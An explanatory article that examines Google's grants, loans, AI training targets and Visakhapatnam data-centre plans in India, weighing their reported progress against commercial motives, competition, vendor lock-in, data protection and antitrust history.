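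If SIDBI lent the ₹110 crore once, it could make 110 loans of the largest size or 440 of the smallest. It could make more over time by relending the repayments. Google expected the same sum to help more small businesses in Europe, where it put $15 million of loan capital into a European Union fund and said this would support more than 1,000 of them.

The smallest loan was 25 times what Villi, the basket maker in Nagaland, borrowed. Another SIDBI scheme, Prayaas, was much closer to Villi's needs. By March 2022 it had paid out ₹342 crore to 21,529 people, or about ₹1.6 lakh each, according to SIDBI's *Working Report 2022* (2022). In loans of that size, Google's money would have reached about 6,900 people.

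Neither Google nor SIDBI appears to have published how much was lent or how many firms borrowed. SIDBI did publish such figures for other schemes, such as the ₹406 crore it approved for 329 firms under AROG, a subsidised scheme for businesses making products or providing services to fight the coronavirus. Its account of direct lending that year names several new schemes but not Google's, and the list of lending partnerships in SIDBI's *Annual Report 2022-23* (2023) does not include Google's scheme either.

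The loans may still have been made. SIDBI had ₹14,150 crore of direct loans outstanding in March 2022, according to its *business performance*, so Google's share would have been less than 1%. SIDBI may have counted the loans under another scheme, or thought the pilot too small to list separately.

Google disclosed more about the American part of the same effort. Its *Continuing to support small businesses* reported that the company had placed more than 90% of its $180 million commitment. But that figure covers money passed to community lenders, who can hold it for some time before any reaches a shop owner.

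### Ten million people trained in AI

In October 2024, Google launched AI Skills House, which aimed to train 10 million Indians in AI through online courses. The courses were available on YouTube and Google Cloud's training site, according to Google (2024). The announcement gave no deadline.

In July 2026, Google's *A Full-Stack Engine for India’s Startups* reported that the company had "skilled" more than 1.5 million Indians over the past three years. That is 15% of 10 million, but the two figures may not cover the same programmes. The July figure isn't limited to AI training, and its three years began more than a year before AI Skills House existed. It could also leave out people who watched the courses on YouTube, where Google can't easily tell who learned anything.

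Even if all 1.5 million came through AI Skills House in its first 21 months, Google would need nearly 12 years from the launch to reach 10 million at that pace.

Google gave a third count in its announcement of the Wadhwani AI grant, saying it had helped more than a million Indian teachers build digital skills over the years. Some of these teachers may be included in the 1.5 million, or none may be. Google could clear this up by publishing one table showing how many people finished each course each year. Until it does, nobody outside the company can tell whether the 10 million target is on track.

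### The $10 billion fund and the recent grants

Google's biggest earlier promise to India was the Google for India Digitization Fund. In July 2020, Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, said the company would invest about $10 billion over five to seven years through equity, partnerships and infrastructure. That period ends in July 2027 at the latest.

Google soon committed more than half of the sum. It paid $4.5 billion for a stake in Jio Platforms, the digital arm of the conglomerate Reliance, and set aside up to $1 billion for Airtel, the other big mobile operator. These were commercial investments, for which Google received shares.

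The grants are far smaller:

| Announced | Recipient | Amount | Purpose |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Central Square Foundation | $4 million | Teaching young people about AI |
| December 2025 | Four government-established AI centres | $8 million in total | Research on health, cities, education and farming |
| December 2025 | IIT Bombay | $2 million | A research hub for Indian-language technology |
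| December 2025 | Wadhwani AI | $4.5 million | An assistant for health workers and a language model for farming |
| January 2026 | Wadhwani AI | ₹85 crore (nearly $10 million) | AI in government education platforms |
| November 2026 | IIT Kharagpur | $5 million | AI research, courses and training |

The December 2025 figures come from Google's *Powering India's AI Progress* (2025). The grants in the table add up to about $33.5 million, and Wadhwani AI gets over 40% of that. The/Nudge's $15 million is larger than any grant in the table.

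Pichai studied at IIT Kharagpur. Its researchers will work on Indian languages, materials science, farming and educational technology, according to IANS's *Google's $5 million support for IIT Kharagpur* (2026).

It is too early to judge most of these grants, but the education grant has a target that outsiders can track. When Google announced the ₹85 crore grant, it said Wadhwani AI's project had already reached around 10 million students and educators, so the grant could not have had much effect on that figure. The goal is to reach nearly 78 million people by the end of 2027, including a million at the start of their careers. That left about 68 million to reach in the roughly two years after the announcement.

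### The $15 billion data centres

Google announced its AI hub in Visakhapatnam in October 2025 and plans to spend the $15 billion on it between 2026 and 2030, an average of $8.2 million a day. At that rate, Google would spend the equivalent of The/Nudge's grant in less than two days.

The hub will have three campuses and undersea cables to Southeast Asia, Australia and Europe. It will run Google's own products, including Search, YouTube and Gemini, and serve outside cloud customers, Google's Alexander Smith told Dhruvaraj (2026) for *Google's $15 billion Vizag AI hub to support local AI services*.

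Google has broken ground on a one-gigawatt data centre, according to *Google In Vizag* (Satya, 2026). By late September, officials had registered 425 acres in the names of two companies, according to the Telugu news outlet Andhrajyothy (2026). The news agency AFP puts the site at 600 acres, so the two figures may not cover the same land.

The state's chief minister, Chandrababu Naidu, has said the first phase will open on 15 August 2028, India's Independence Day, according to Aruna (2026), in *Google Data Centre To Be Inaugurated On August 15, 2028*. That date looks optimistic, because Smith told Business Standard in late August 2026 that the first phase would take another 24 to 30 months, according to Deshmukh (2026), in *Google、ヴィシャーカーパトナムに1GWのAIハブ*, a Japanese blog post about the interview. His estimate puts the opening in late August 2028 at the earliest.

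Many people who live nearby fear that the data centre will strain water and power supplies and bring few jobs, according to The New Indian Express' *Google faces backlash against India data centre* (2026). Chandala Sadamma, a farmer, received more than $82,000 for two acres of mango and cashew trees, but said that seeing the cleared land made her feel like crying. Activists want the state to stop approving data centres until it publishes independent studies of their effects.

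Google's answer on water is fairly strong. Its own assessment found pressure on the local watershed, so it chose air cooling instead of water cooling, according to The New Indian Express' *Power, water, jobs* (2026). The company says it will pay for the grid upgrades it needs and invest in new clean energy, but it doesn't disclose how much power each site can draw. Smith says independent experts assess each site before work starts. Publishing those assessments would meet much of the activists' demand.

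On 1 December 2026, Google and the Andhra Pradesh government added to the plan. Google will open a plant in Visakhapatnam to assemble AI computing equipment, develop a logistics centre with a partner, and pay for batteries on the local grid, according to The New Indian Express's *Google takes Vizag AI hub beyond digital infrastructure* (2026). The package also includes support for MSMEs, Gemini training for teachers, and AI training for staff at a public hospital, according to NYOOOZ's *Google’s Andhra Pradesh plan adds an AI equipment facility and logistics campus* (2026). Andhra Pradesh's teachers could use the Telugu lessons that Google promised in May.

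### What Google gets in return

The Andhra Pradesh package is the clearest sign that Google's giving is linked to its business. The company needs land, power lines and permits from the state for decades. Training the state's teachers costs Google little and gives ministers a benefit to show voters who won't work in a data centre. Google hasn't described the training as part of a bargain, but it calls being a "good neighbour" an obligation that comes with the investment.

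India is also one of the largest markets for almost everything Google makes. About 95% of the country's smartphones run Android. In AI, however, Google has a serious rival in OpenAI, whose chief executive, Sam Altman, said in February 2026 that ChatGPT had 100 million weekly users in India.

To catch up, Google began offering its paid Gemini plan free for 18 months in October 2025 to customers of Jio, a company it partly owns, who had unlimited 5G plans. The plan normally cost ₹1,950 a month. The first free subscriptions run out in April 2027, and Google will then find out how many Indians will pay. A teacher who has planned lessons with Gemini for a year is more likely to pay than someone who has rarely used it.

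Small businesses can become Google customers in more ways than teachers can. A shop that gets online may buy advertising, the source of most of Google's revenue. The developer who builds the shop's app may rent computing from Google Cloud. The Google Pay app has offered loans from partner lenders in India since at least 2024, and helping small firms get formal credit is one of The/Nudge's three aims.

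As a rough example, if the grant led only 100,000 businesses, about 0.1% of those registered, to pay Google ₹500 a month, Google would take in ₹60 crore a year. In a little over two years, that revenue would match the grant of about ₹140 crore. But Google can't count on getting even that many customers, because only 3.5% of Indian firms in the World Bank's survey had bought any AI software, and those firms were larger than most.

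Google could also get some of the grant back through sales of cloud computing. If The/Nudge's developers spent a fifth of it on Google Cloud, Google would receive $3 million. Google hasn't said publicly whether it will give them free computing, as it often does for nonprofits.

I'd expect the money itself to matter less to Google than the habits and goodwill.

Three million dollars is a trivial sum for a company that can spend $15 billion on one project, and millions of people who turn to Gemini first could be worth a great deal to it. A free lesson can still save a teacher an hour, whatever Google's reasons for offering it, but those reasons make Google likely to leave out things such as a fair comparison with other companies' tools.

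### What rival companies offer

Google's competitors want the same customers. Microsoft plans to invest $17.5 billion in India over four years, and Amazon plans to invest more than $35 billion, according to Inc42's *Google's India AI Push*. Amazon's figure runs to 2030 and covers all its Indian businesses, including warehouses and deliveries, so it isn't comparable with the cost of Google's data centres.

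The companies have also competed to give AI away. OpenAI offered Indians a free year of ChatGPT Go, a cheaper paid version of its chatbot, and Perplexity gave away its AI search engine through Airtel. OpenAI's offer began in November 2025, so the first free years have just ended.

OpenAI focused on access for schools, saying in August 2025 that it would give about 500,000 ChatGPT licences to Indian teachers and students within six months. Google offers more instruction, and Maharashtra's target alone is 400,000 teachers. Microsoft aims to teach AI skills to 20 million Indians by 2030, but that target isn't specific to teachers. Amazon has promised AI education for 4 million government-school pupils by the same year.

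Amazon also has the largest target for small firms. It says it will bring AI to 15 million of them by 2030, and will probably do so mostly through tools for people who sell on its site. Microsoft's 60-day programme for 3,000 MSMEs is much smaller but gives each firm far more attention. Meta has an advantage neither can easily match, because its free agent works inside WhatsApp, where many shopkeepers already talk to customers.

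Unlike these, Google's grant goes to a nonprofit, The/Nudge, which could in principle choose whichever company's model works best in Bhojpuri or costs least per answer. If it is free to do that, its tools could be more useful to business owners than anything a single company would build for its own customers.

This rivalry is good for state governments, at least for now, because a state that several companies want to work with can ask for better terms, such as lessons that cover more than one company's tools.

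### Dependence on one supplier

The worry is that free tools will become expensive once people rely on them. Google has done something similar with online storage. It used to give schools and universities an unlimited amount, but in 2022 it began limiting each institution to a shared 100 terabytes unless the institution paid for more. That is plenty for a small school, but some large universities had to delete files or pay for storage they hadn't budgeted for.

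If Maharashtra's 400,000 teachers all came to rely on Gemini accounts and Google then charged ₹100 per teacher a month, the state would owe ₹48 crore a year. It could refuse, but teachers would then have to move their saved lessons and learn another tool, so the state might well pay.

Google can fairly reply that chatbots are easier to swap than most software, since a teacher can type the same request into ChatGPT. The company has also put 22 versions of Gemma, its family of freely downloadable models, on the Indian government's AI platform. A developer who builds on Gemma can keep running it on suitable computers even if Google changes its prices or loses interest.

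Tools built into public services are harder to replace. HealthVaani, Wadhwani AI's assistant for community health and childcare workers, uses one Gemini model to translate, write and check answers, and another to find relevant passages in its documents. To replace the second model, developers would have to reprocess all the documents and retest the system's medical answers in every language.

### A private company in public systems

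Critics also worry that a company that pays for public systems will shape them. Google is helping Chaudhary Charan Singh University, a state university in Meerut, use Gemini and Google Cloud in teaching and administration. The skills ministry intends to draw on this pilot for a national framework for colleges. A framework based on one company's products could easily favor what those products do well, even if no one intended that.

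The counterargument is that the government stays in charge and can turn Google down. It owns the education platforms that Wadhwani AI is improving, set up the four AI centres that share the $8 million, and is paying Indian companies such as Sarvam AI to build their own models.

That is true, but an official offered a working system for free has little reason to spend a year comparing alternatives. Governments could guard against this by running any such pilot with at least two suppliers before writing national guidance. They could also insist on contracts that let them take their data elsewhere in a usable form.

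### Pupils' and businesses' data

India's main data protection law, the Digital Personal Data Protection Act, dates from 2023, but most of it isn't in force yet. The government published the detailed rules in November 2025 and set out three stages:

| From | What takes effect |
|---|---|
| November 2025 | The Data Protection Board, which will hear complaints and impose fines |
| November 2026 | Registration of consent managers, services through which people can give and withdraw consent |
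| May 2027 | Most duties of companies and schools, including those on consent, security and children's data |

On that timetable, Maharashtra's 18-month training will have been running for about 11 months before the main duties apply. Until then, India relies on rules from 2011, which give special protection to data such as passwords, bank details and medical records, but not to pupils' marks.

From May 2027, organisations will generally need a parent's verifiable consent to process a child's data. They also must not track children or target advertisements at them, with fines of up to ₹200 crore. Schools are exempt when they monitor pupils for educational purposes or safety, but this probably would not cover a teacher who pastes a class's marks into a personal chatbot account.

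The Act covers personal data, so it will protect a shop's list of customers' phone numbers but not its profit margins or stock levels. Protection for those depends on the terms of whatever tool the owner uses. This matters for The/Nudge's work because loan applications need this sort of information. An owner might reasonably want to know whether a lender, a developer or Google can see the shop's accounts after the loan is refused.

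Since 2024 Google has let Indian organisations store data and run one of its Gemini models entirely within India, and it announced further options of this kind in July 2026, according to Free Press Journal. Banks and government departments may need this. But keeping data in India doesn't determine who may read it or what they may use it for, and the option is for organisations. Google can use conversations from personal Gemini accounts to improve its models unless the user turns this off. A teacher or shopkeeper with a free account would benefit more from learning about that setting than from a data centre in Visakhapatnam.

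### Google and the competition authority

The Competition Commission of India fined Google ₹1,337.76 crore in October 2022, more than nine times the value of The/Nudge's grant. It found that Google had abused its control of Android, partly by requiring phone makers that wanted its app store to install a bundle of Google apps. In March 2023 an appeal tribunal upheld the fine but cancelled four of the commission's ten orders to change how Google did business.

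In the same month as the first fine, the commission fined Google another ₹936.44 crore over rules that made app developers use Google's own payment system. The tribunal cut this second fine to about ₹217 crore in March 2025, and that August the Supreme Court agreed to hear appeals in these disputes. Google also paid about ₹20 crore in 2025 to settle a case about Android on televisions.

Google argues that Android is free for phone makers, has helped make smartphones cheap, and lets people install rival apps. It also points to the money Android makes for others. Prokerala's *Google launches new AI tools, partnerships to support India's AI ecosystem* (2026) reports that Android and its app store generated an estimated ₹5.3 lakh crore for app publishers and the wider Indian economy in 2025, but this estimate doesn't show whether developers would have earned more under different rules.

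None of these rulings was about Gemini, and teaching people to use a product is legal. The Android case is still relevant because it was about how a company gets people to start using its apps, and most people never change what comes with their phone. If Gemini is already on the phone, free with the data plan and the subject of teachers' official training, a better Indian rival could struggle to get noticed. So far, though, ChatGPT's popularity in India suggests that people will seek out a different chatbot when they like it.

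### Why states and nonprofits accept the help

Politicians of different parties have welcomed Google. Karnataka's chief minister, D.K. Shivakumar, told a Google event in July that the company had transformed how students learn and businesses grow, and called this "an extraordinary contribution". Nara Lokesh, the Andhra Pradesh minister for education and technology, called his state's partnership "a pivotal step" towards becoming a global centre for AI. Neither is neutral, because states compete hard for Google's investment and ministers are unlikely to criticise a company at a launch.

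Their practical argument is stronger than their praise. State education departments can't build a model like Gemini, and most can't easily pay for one. Teachers will use chatbots anyway, so even a short free lesson on checking the answers may be better than none. A state that waited for a course with no commercial interest behind it could wait years while its teachers picked up habits on their own.

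Without Google's money, nonprofits often have to settle for a much smaller project, because few Indian donors will pay for engineers, translation and testing on the scale of a $15 million grant. SIDBI's chairman, Sivasubramanian Ramann, made a similar point about credit in 2021, saying he hoped the bank's partnership with Google would help it lend to more small firms.

Google's help in health care can leave the recipient fairly independent of the company. Khushi Baby, an Indian nonprofit, carried out more than 35 million tuberculosis screenings in Rajasthan in 2025 with software based on Google's Open Health Stack. The tools are open source, so Khushi Baby can keep using and changing them even if Google stops supporting the project. Google hasn't published how many cases the screenings found, or how many would have been missed otherwise.
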